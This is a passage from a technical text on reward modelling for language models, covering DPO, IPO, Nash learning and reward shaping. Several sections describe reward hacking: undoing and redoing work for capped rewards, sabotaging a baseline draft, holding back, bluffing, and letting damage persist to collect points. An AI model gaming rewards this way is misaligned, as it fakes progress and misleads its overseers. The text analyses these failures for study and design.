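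A reward model usually sees only one judgment per pair, so it has to infer frequencies from pairs that resemble each other. Fitting means adjusting its parameters to lower the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the document, $y_w$ the summary that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. A gap of 1 point costs 0.31 when the labeller agrees with it and 1.31 when the labeller disagrees. If 73% of labellers agree, the average cost is lowest at a gap of 0.99, the figure from the formula.

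The fit adds predictions that no labeller made. If B also beats C 73% of the time, C is another point lower, and the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. The fit also adds a scale, which Bradley-Terry derives from how often judgments disagree, rather than from a person's choices between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Nearly everyone prefers a summary without a typo to the same summary with one, so the gap in scores is large even though the improvement is trivial. If labellers split 60 to 40 over whether a summary should mention the layoffs or the lawsuit, the gap is only 0.4 points, even if both sides care a great deal.

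The standard model also assumes that all labellers share one set of scores. Liu, Shi and Sun describe extensions that give each labeller a reliability parameter or their own scores. Someone still has to decide whether the reward should represent the average labeller, a particular group or each user separately.

Comparisons cannot determine the level of the scores, because adding 10 points to the score of every summary of one document leaves the gaps between them unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 4 for a summary of one report and 2 for a summary of another is no evidence that the first summary is better. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but this zero is arbitrary, like the zero of a utility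 scale, and does not mark the point at which a summary becomes acceptable.

Some sets of comparisons don't fit the formula exactly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time. The first two results put A 2 points above C, but the third puts it only 1 point above. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit puts A 0.68 points above B and B 0.68 points above C, which predicts win rates of 66%, 66% and 80%.

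Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best fit gets each summary's average win rate right, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. The average is over the summaries that labellers saw, so the scores depend on which model wrote the summaries. If that model seldom writes B, and A and C are compared nine times as often as either of the other pairs, the gap between neighbouring scores drops to 0.53, even though the labellers' preferences within each pair are unchanged.

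### The target that the penalty creates

On its own, the score would push the policy towards whichever text scores highest. The KL penalty changes the destination, and a short derivation shows where it moves. For a single document, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to summary $y$, and $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. Now multiply each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

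$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in $J$ cancels the reference probabilities:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Therefore, $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give the full proof in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

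The following table applies the formula to three summaries.

| Summary | Reward | Reference model | Target, $\beta = 1$ | Target, $\beta = 0.5$ | Target, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 28% | 54% | 99.97% |
| B | 0 | 60% | 61% | 43% | 0.03% |
| C | −1 | 30% | 11% | 3% | almost 0% |

The comparison "better than" now defines a target end state, which is a policy rather than a single summary. Any change to these probabilities lowers $J$, even one that makes the highest-scoring summary more common. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy still writes the worst summary 11% of the time.

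The conversion also works in reverse. Any policy that gives some probability to everything the reference model can write is the target for the reward $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, so a developer who knew exactly which mix of replies to aim for could write that mix as a reward. In RLHF, the target instead follows from the labellers' judgments, the reference model and $\beta$, and nobody looks at it before training starts.

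A fixed target can still be a bad one. If the reward model overrates a summary by 1 point, the target multiplies that summary's odds against any other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. With a weak penalty, a modest scoring error can therefore make overrated summaries nearly all of what the assistant writes, which is one route to overoptimization.

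The target also fixes one set of priorities. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that concentrating a model on a single weighting of goals reduces flexibility when those goals are uncertain. Gans more generally advises training systems to predict accurately and applying preferences afterwards, so that people can revise the preferences easily. Building the preferences in can be better when people find it hard to turn raw predictions into good decisions. A manager who just wants a usable summary is arguably in that position, but the model will need new comparisons and more training whenever the priorities change.

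### Training on the comparisons directly

The formula for the target also gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it is the same for both summaries of a document, so it disappears from the gap between them. Rafailov and colleagues put the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula and got a loss that applies to the policy itself. For a given document, it is

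$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $s(y)$ is the score that the policy implies for summary $y$. This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each update makes the preferred summary more probable and the rejected one less so. The update is larger when the policy's implied scores put the pair in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to write new summaries during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

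DPO still has a reward, which is implicit in the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever a best-fitting set of finite scores exists, even if the labellers' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. So in principle, switching to DPO doesn't help a developer who is worried about maximising a learned score.

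In practice, the two methods differ because data are limited and models are imperfect. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that a separate reward model can work better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions are wrong. They find DPO most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to represent the preferences. Sun and van der Schaar list PPO and DPO among the widely used algorithms for RLHF, along with REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method.

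### When every labeller agrees

Unanimous judgments violate the condition that the scores be finite. If everyone prefers A to B, then $P(A \succ B) = 1$ and the score gap $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, which is also infinite. It therefore never produces B, however large $\beta$ is, even though the penalty is meant to keep it close to the reference model.

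Azar and colleagues raised this objection and pointed out that it applies even when people don't all agree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose A about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$), and with only one judgment per pair, every pair looks unanimous.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" tests DPO on three options, with one comparison for each pair. The first option won both of its comparisons, and the second beat the third. After training, DPO always chose the first option, at every penalty strength tested. The paper suggests that ordinary RLHF suffers less because reward models never quite fit the data. When an exact fit would require an infinite gap between two options' rewards, the reward model outputs a finite gap, so the penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this accidental protection.

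The trouble comes from the logarithm. On the Bradley-Terry scale, going from a 99% win rate to 99.6% is worth as much as going from 50% to 73%. The remedy that Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the win probability itself as the reward:

$$\max_\pi \; P(\pi \succ \mu) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the summaries for comparison, and $P(\pi \succ \mu)$ is the probability that a labeller prefers a summary from $\pi$ to one from $\mu$. This reward is at most 1, so the penalty always has an effect.

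Their simplest example has two options, A and B, which the reference model and $\mu$ each choose half the time. Everyone prefers A. Against an option drawn at random from $\mu$, A wins 3/4 of the time (counting A against A as half a win) and B wins 1/4. The gap in reward is 1/2, so the best policy chooses A with probability $\sigma\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$. That is 51% at $\beta = 10$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO would always choose A at all three values of $\beta$.

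As with DPO, developers can train on the comparisons directly. Let $h$ be how far the policy has moved in favour of the winner, compared with the reference model:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, but IPO's loss falls only until $h$ reaches $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ and then rises. Given the same judgment from the labeller, DPO therefore pushes $h$ in one direction without limit, while IPO moves it a fixed distance.

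That distance depends only on the ratio of the two summaries' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that neither IPO nor DPO controls how far each summary's probability moves from the reference. Azar and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, but labellers compare only A with B. Any policy with the right ratio of A to B then minimises the loss, even if it writes C 99% of the time.

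A bounded reward has a drawback too. It treats an improvement from 99% to 100% the same as one from 50% to 51%, which may be wrong if the last 1% consists of dangerous replies. Azar and colleagues' experiments have at most four options, so they are stronger evidence for the flaw in DPO than for IPO being the better choice for language models.

### Win rate as the objective

A developer can also raise the win rate without changing the policy at all. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ summaries from the reference model, scores them and returns the best one. To find how often it beats one fresh draw from the same model, imagine all $n + 1$ summaries together. If there are no ties, each is equally likely to be the best, and $n$ of them belong to the best-of-n side. Its win rate is therefore

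$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The formula gives 80% for 4 samples, 94% for 16 and 99% for 99. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper limit, because ties lower the win rate. If a model can give only two replies and gives each half the time, best-of-n never wins more than 75% of the time. The formula is nearly exact when every reply is improbable, as with most long texts. Whatever scores the replies also determines these win rates, so if that is a reward model, people may prefer the chosen summary less often.

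Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Changing three summaries' scores from 1, 0 and −1 to 1,000, 2 and 1.9 would not affect which summary it returns, but would change the target of KL-penalised training.

Rescaling the reward during training gives some of the same robustness. Beirami and colleagues replace each reply's score with the share of the reference model's replies that it beats, counting ties as half. If the reference model writes A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%, and A is best and C worst, their new scores are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.15. A policy's average score is its win rate against the reference model. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these scores also mean the same thing from one document to another. However, they are relative to the reference model, so high scores are easy to get when that model is poor.

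Maximising the average score and maximising the win rate are different aims, even when the Bradley-Terry formula fits perfectly. An example from Munos and colleagues can be applied to three summaries with scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Suppose an assistant can either always write the middle summary, or write the worst summary two-thirds of the time and the best summary the rest of the time. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but the middle summary beats it 50.5% of the time. The best summary's large lead raises the mixture's average a lot, but each comparison it wins still counts as only one win.

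A fixed opponent can also become too easy to beat. Munos and colleagues trained several summarisation policies and used a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge them against one another. A policy trained only to beat the reference model beat it 94% of the time, but beat an RLHF-trained policy only 15% of the time. Comparison with a stronger opponent would have shown the difference much earlier.

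### Preferences that run in a circle

The choice of opponent matters most when no summary beats all the others. Labellers who are each consistent can together produce a cycle of preferences, as the parties who ranked need, utility and liberty did. In an example from Munos and colleagues, two labellers out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry gives all three summaries the same score because each wins half of its comparisons overall, so it predicts a 50% win rate in every pair, when the preferred summary actually wins 67% of the time.

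Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads both summaries and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. Training then becomes a game between two policies, each trying to write the summary that wins. The solution is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is the policy that does best against its toughest rival. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

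For the three summaries, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities with which a policy writes A, B and C. Its win rates against rivals that always write the same summary are

- against A: $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c-b}{6}$
- against B: $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-c}{6}$
- against C: $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-a}{6}$

To avoid losing to any of the three summaries, the policy needs $c \ge b$, $a \ge c$ and $b \ge a$. These hold together only if $a = b = c$, so the equilibrium policy writes each summary a third of the time. A policy that always wrote A would lose to C two times out of three.

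The equilibrium is another end state in the space of policies. A policy has reached it if it wins at least half the time against every rival. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers on related problems call such a policy a von Neumann winner. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) measures how far a policy is from the equilibrium by its duality gap, which is zero only there.

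Some games have several equilibria, but Munos and colleagues prove that adding a KL penalty for both players leaves exactly one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players favour better options without always choosing the best.

Munos and colleagues argue that an even mixture reflects a divided population better than a single winner. They also show that a slight change in the size of one group can make a reward-maximising policy switch entirely from one reply to another, while the equilibrium barely changes. Part of this contrast arises because they leave out the KL penalty, and including it would make the reward-maximising policy change gradually too.

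The equilibrium is harder to defend when the circle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. On average, A wins 65% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 35%. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison therefore ranks A first, and a language model that maximises this reward without a penalty always writes A. At the equilibrium, the language model writes A and B one-sixth of the time each, and C two-thirds of the time. C gets the most weight because it is the only summary that beats A. This mix guards against the worst opponent, but a developer who wants to please as many readers as possible has no obvious reason to show most of them C.

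In practice, developers have to approximate the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference model, using its predicted chance of winning as the reward. In a summarisation test with PaLM 2 Large as the judge, one version beat the RLHF policy 60% of the time. The researchers warn against concluding from this that Nash learning is better, because the two methods relied on different learned models and had received little tuning.

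*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports a proof by Calandriello and colleagues that IPO also finds a Nash equilibrium through self-play if it keeps training on fresh comparisons. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the two-player objective to diffusion models, which generate images.

A preference model has one clear practical advantage over a reward model. With enough data, its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other summaries labellers saw, so developers can keep it and add to it as the policy changes. Munos and colleagues also suggest that optimising preferences directly could help avoid reward hacking. This is less convincing, because the equilibrium is only as good as the preference model's predictions. If the preference model wrongly favours a misleading summary over every alternative, the equilibrium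 without a penalty is to write that summary every time.

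## Rewarding improvement over a baseline

A pairwise comparison sets one summary against another. When an assistant revises its own work, developers can also compare each draft with the one before it and pay for the difference. If $V(s_t)$ is the value of the draft after step $t$, the reward for that step is

$$r_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

This looks like a purely directional objective, since it pays for getting better and mentions no destination. But when the rewards for a whole job are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

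$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \big(V(s_1) - V(s_0)\big) + \dots + \big(V(s_T) - V(s_{T-1})\big) = V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

Suppose successive drafts are worth 40, 55, 50 and 80. The rewards are 15, −5 and 30. They form a telescoping sum, so they add up to the last value minus the first, which is 40.

Every attempt at the same job starts from the same draft, so subtracting the starting value doesn't change which attempt scores highest. A system that maximises total improvement therefore does what it would do if developers scored only the finished draft. If $V$ is 1 for a summary with the five facts in under 100 words and 0 for anything else, the improvement reward is an end-state objective. If $V$ is an open-ended quality score, the improvement reward is also open-ended and as easy to overoptimise as $V$ itself.

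Rewarding improvement fails if the system can influence the baseline. Raising a draft's score from 20 to 70 earns 50 points, while raising it from 80 to 95 earns only 15. An assistant that writes its own first draft and is rewarded only for the revisions does best by writing the first draft badly.

### Adding hints without changing the goal

Developers more often add an improvement reward to some other reward, a practice called reward shaping. This helps because a system can learn from the extra rewards before it ever finishes the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards can be added without changing which behavior is optimal.

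Their answer uses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state is. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With that discount, the extra rewards also telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the task is over, the hints add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no behaviour can change. Likewise, from any later state $s$ onwards, they add up to $-\Phi(s)$ whatever the system does next, so every available action loses the same amount and the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same with and without the hints. They also prove that any other kind of added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.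 Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

If a finished draft kept a potential of 80, the hints would reward final quality and become part of the objective. Without the $\gamma$ in front of $\Phi(s')$, a system could gain reward by improving a draft and then undoing the improvement. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going from 0 to 10 and back would earn $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$ point after discounting the second step. With the correct formula, the two discounted steps earn 9 and −9, which cancel.

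The ideal potential would be the total reward that the best policy can still expect from each state. Developers don't know this total at the start of training, so they use rough estimates, such as the distance left to a goal. A poor estimate can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value, adding the hints has the same effect as starting from different estimates, so the potential acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

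### Spoiling a draft to repair it

The guarantee fails if the reward rises with gains but doesn't fall with losses. For example, an assistant could raise a draft's score from 70 to 100 with some work.

| Step | Draft's value | Reward for gains only | Reward for gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the deadline | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| Put it back | 70 | +20 | +20 |
| Delete it again | 50 | 0 | −20 |
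| Put it back again | 70 | +20 | +20 |
| Total | | 40 | 0 |

Finishing the draft properly would earn 30 points. Two rounds of vandalism already earn more, and the assistant can keep going.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

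Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions with a goal worth 100 at the right-hand end. Each move subtracts 1, and each move to the right adds a bonus of 3. Going right and then left earns $2 - 1 = 1$, so without a time limit, the rider can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If each move to the left subtracts a further 3, the same loop earns $2 - 4 = -2$, and the rider earns more by heading for the goal.

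Recent systems for training AI agents penalize lost progress, but they often limit the size of each reward to keep training stable, which can let an agent gain reward by repeatedly undoing and restoring its progress. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score progress from 0 to 1 by which of a task's requirements an agent has met. A requirement counts for less when something it depends on is broken. They reward the change in this score at each step, but in most of their set-ups they cap gains and losses at 0.3. If an agent loses 0.6 of its progress in one step and restores it in two equal steps, it is penalized 0.3 and rewarded 0.6, so it gains 0.3 overall for returning to where it started. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cap can stop the rewards from adding up to the overall change in progress, and they don't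 claim that their reward preserves the best policy.

In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train coding agents on changes in the number of passing tests. When the task is to write a whole repository, they count at most three tests gained per step but up to six lost. An agent therefore can't increase its reward by breaking a few tests and then repairing them, but it still could by breaking many at once. If it broke twelve tests in one step, it would lose credit for only six, and repairing them three at a time would give it credit for all twelve. The reward for the finished code would have to outweigh that net gain of six.

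When an agent is fixing a bug, Cui and colleagues instead credit each relevant file by the fullest view the agent has had of it so far, so rereading the same material earns nothing. Rewarding only new highs prevents the agent from collecting reward in a loop, because the total reward can't exceed the best value reached minus the starting value. This suits reading, since losing sight of a file doesn't damage the code. It would be a poor rule for a draft, because an assistant could reach a score of 80, ruin the draft and keep the reward.

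### When holding back pays

A telescoping reward gives the same total for one large improvement as for ten small ones that add up to it, but many bonus schemes don't. Suppose a manager scores an assistant's weekly summary out of 100, and the assistant gets one bonus point each time the score beats the previous week's. The assistant currently scores 50 and could score 90 immediately.

| Plan | Points after ten weeks | Average quality |
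|---|---|---|
| Jump to 90 in the first week and stay there | 1 | 90 |
| Improve by 4 a week | 10 | 72 |

The bonus is the same whatever the size of the gain, so splitting a gain into smaller ones increases the total reward. A cap has a similar effect. If a step can earn at most 0.3, an improvement of 0.9 earns three times as much in three equal steps as in one.

Rewarding the full size of each gain removes the incentive to split improvements into small steps, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to improve quickly. Staying at 50 for nine weeks and jumping to 90 in the tenth earns 40 points, the same as jumping in the first week. Discounting later rewards helps, but if the manager needs a good summary every week, it makes more sense to reward each week's quality instead of improvement.

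Economists know a version of this problem from central planning. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes the use of current performance in setting future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A firm that does well this year earns more now but faces a harder target next year. In the simplest case, the firm earns a bonus $b$ for each unit above its target, and the target is whatever it produced last year. Its total bonus is then

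$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} b\,(y_t - y_{t-1}) = b\,(y_T - y_0)$$

where $y_t$ is output in year $t$. This is the telescoping sum again, but here it does harm. An extra unit this year earns $b$ now and costs $b$ next year, so in every year but the last, the firm gets nothing for the extra effort. If the target rises by only half of any increase and depends only on the previous year, the firm keeps half of the bonus.

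*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies a planner who can't commit to keeping a firm's incentive scheme unchanged. The firm's productivity is either high or low, and only the firm knows which. The planner sees one year's output and then sets the terms for the next. A productive firm makes more profit when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to hide its productivity by producing less. To get the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to offer first-year terms that would be too generous if the scheme lasted only one year.

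The evidence on people is mixed. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in experiments, but competition between firms or between workers nearly eliminated them. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after managers performed well. But the managers then found their new targets easier, which suggests that the targets rose by less than the managers' ability to meet them. A rising target is therefore not enough to make holding back worthwhile.

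An AI system can gain reward by holding back only if its reward covers several periods and its performance in one period sets the baseline for the next. A long-running assistant whose monthly reward depends on beating the previous month has a reason to hold back, while a summariser scored on one document at a time during training does not.

### Progress through a chain of reasoning

Developers usually reward a language model only for its final answer to a mathematics problem, so a good first step in a failed solution counts as a failure. They could instead score each step by the model's chance of success from there, but that rewards a good position whether or not the step helped. If the chance stays at 90%, ten steps that do nothing would earn 0.9 points each, or 9 in total. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model rewarded according to a strong solver's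 chance of success learned only to rephrase the question.

They propose rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success instead. A separate model, the prover, tries to finish the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. The step's reward is the prover's success rate after the step minus its success rate before it. Developers add this to the reward for a correct final answer. To save computation, they train a verifier to predict these differences.

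The prover has to differ from the model in training. Standard policy-gradient methods already credit each step with its effect on the model's own chance of success, so adding the same quantity again only makes the updates larger. A prover that almost always succeeds is no use either, because no step makes a difference to it. Setlur and colleagues build suitable provers by best-of-n sampling from the model, with $K$ attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Take a step that raises $p$ from 20% to 40%:

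| Attempts | Success before the step | Success after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 59% | 87% | 0.28 |
| 32 | 99.92% | almost 100% | 0.0008 |

When they used the verifier to guide a search through possible solutions on the MATH benchmark, four attempts worked best. The search was over 8% more accurate than using a final-answer verifier to choose among complete solutions. They also used progress rewards to train two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 11% and 15%, more than 7% ahead of training on final answers alone, and the models needed about a sixth as much training data to match the accuracy of that method. The best prover for training both models was the original 2-billion-parameter model, although the models in training soon overtook it.

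Those gains don't reflect much of the computation needed to measure progress. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution into six segments and estimated the chance of success at each cut by sampling four continuations. They compared this progress reward with ordinary GRPO, which scores each solution against others for the same problem. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the progress reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all the text generated, so the same amount of text allowed 50 updates with the progress reward and 584 without it. The progress reward was 14.3 points behind when both methods generated the same amount of text, and 7.8 points behind when they trained for the same time.

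This is strong evidence against sampling continuations during training, but weaker evidence against Setlur and colleagues' method. The continuations came from the model being trained, the one choice of prover that their theory rules out, and a trained verifier takes much less compute to run than fresh samples. Reports that progress rewards speed up training still need checking when they count only updates, not the compute used for each one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for example, uses a language model's progress scores as rewards and measures the benefit in training steps. In robotics, sampling continuations may be impractical. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that nobody can reset a real robot to the same state over and over to see how often it succeeds.

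Step rewards can also be overoptimized. When Singh and colleagues gave the progress reward a heavy weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% over the run, even though the reward's updates still pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of what would raise accuracy. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce more and more "thinking" steps, which its reward model overrated, and fewer steps that solved anything. Comparing each step with the average step made the model put its whole answer into one very long step. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent earned rising scores for its turns while its final results got worse after update 30. It kept gathering evidence and often never committed to an edit. Fading out the turn-by-turn reward between updates 20 and 30 helped. On one type of task, the agent then improved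 by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 when it was rewarded only for results.

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a measure of progress that also counts speed. After each stretch of reasoning, it compares the model's chance of success with that of the best possible reasoner, then adds up the shortfalls. If two models start with the same chance of success and both end at 90%, they have made the same total progress, but the one that got there sooner has a smaller total shortfall. This measure suits a model that may have to stop and answer at an unpredictable point.

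### Improvement over what?

The last state is only one possible baseline. Suppose a shared report is worth 50 in the morning. A colleague's planned edits would bring it to 60 by evening without any help, and last year's assistant would have brought it to 63. This year's assistant brings it to 65.

| Baseline | Value | Credit to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The morning's draft | 50 | +15 |
| Doing nothing | 60 | +5 |
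| Last year's assistant (a reference policy) | 63 | +2 |

The second row is the fairest measure of what the assistant contributed. For training, the choice matters less than it seems. As long as the assistant can't affect the baseline, each row subtracts a fixed number, and all three rank its possible results in the same order. (A win rate against a reference model also uses the third kind of baseline.)

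A more serious mistake is to fix the reward itself at the reference policy's level. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models that could either make an unproved claim for a guaranteed reward or attempt a refutation. Some models were rewarded for refutations that a checker accepted. Others were rewarded for refutations at random, at the rate at which the starting model's refutations had been valid. At first, attempting a refutation brought the same average reward under both schemes, slightly less than the unproved claim did. In one such test, all four models trained with the checker got better at refutation and ended up giving the honest verdict 68% to 85% of the time. All four trained with random rewards collapsed into bluffing, because getting better at refutation did not increase their reward.

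The baseline also matters when a reward treats losses differently from gains. Researchers have studied this most closely in impact measures, which penalise an agent for side effects on its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalise an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state:

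$$d(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(0,\; R(b_t; x) - R(s_t; x)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $b_t$ the baseline state, $S$ the set of all states, and $R(s; x)$ a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is large.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every change, including those other people cause. In one example, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. Eating it is irreversible, so the agent has a reason to snatch it away. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline solves this problem but creates another. In a second example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so after collecting the reward,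 the agent can put the vase back and let it break without incurring a penalty.

The stepwise baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step, starting from the state it has already reached. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so putting it back on the belt counts as a loss. In small grid worlds, this baseline avoided both problems. To catch delayed effects, such as a script that will delete a file at midnight, one has to project the results of both acting and doing nothing forward in time.

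Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), also compares each action with doing nothing, but it asks how the action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Its penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so an assistant that acquires far more computing power than its task needs pays for that too. In their grid worlds, even randomly generated goals were enough to prevent most of the side effects they tested.

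A stepwise baseline is good for limiting harm but risky for rewarding improvement. Suppose an assistant leaves a faulty script running that takes 10 points an hour off the shared report. Each hour, doing nothing would let the report fall from 70 to 60, so the assistant earns 10 points by holding it at 70. After five hours it has earned 50 points for a report that is no better than before, and it would stop earning points if it fixed the script. If the baseline were the previous state instead, the assistant would earn nothing for those five hours.

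## Naming a fixed goal and testing for success

An assistant that earns points for keeping a decaying report at 70 has no reason to fix the script that damages it. A designer can give it a reason by naming the finished result and rewarding only that. The assistant then earns 1 if the script is fixed and the report is complete, and 0 otherwise.

The simplest way to write such a signal is to specify a target state of the world. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other move, so nobody had to compare routes to score it. The episode ended when the agent reached the object or after 200 moves.

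Most goals are harder to recognise than a red cross. If designers can show what success looks like but can't define it, they can collect examples of good outcomes and train a classifier to tell them from failures. The classifier is a learned proxy, much like a reward model, and a system may find bad outcomes that the classifier accepts. If designers can define success, an ordinary program can test for it. For the five-fact summary, the program would count the words and look for the facts.

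### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

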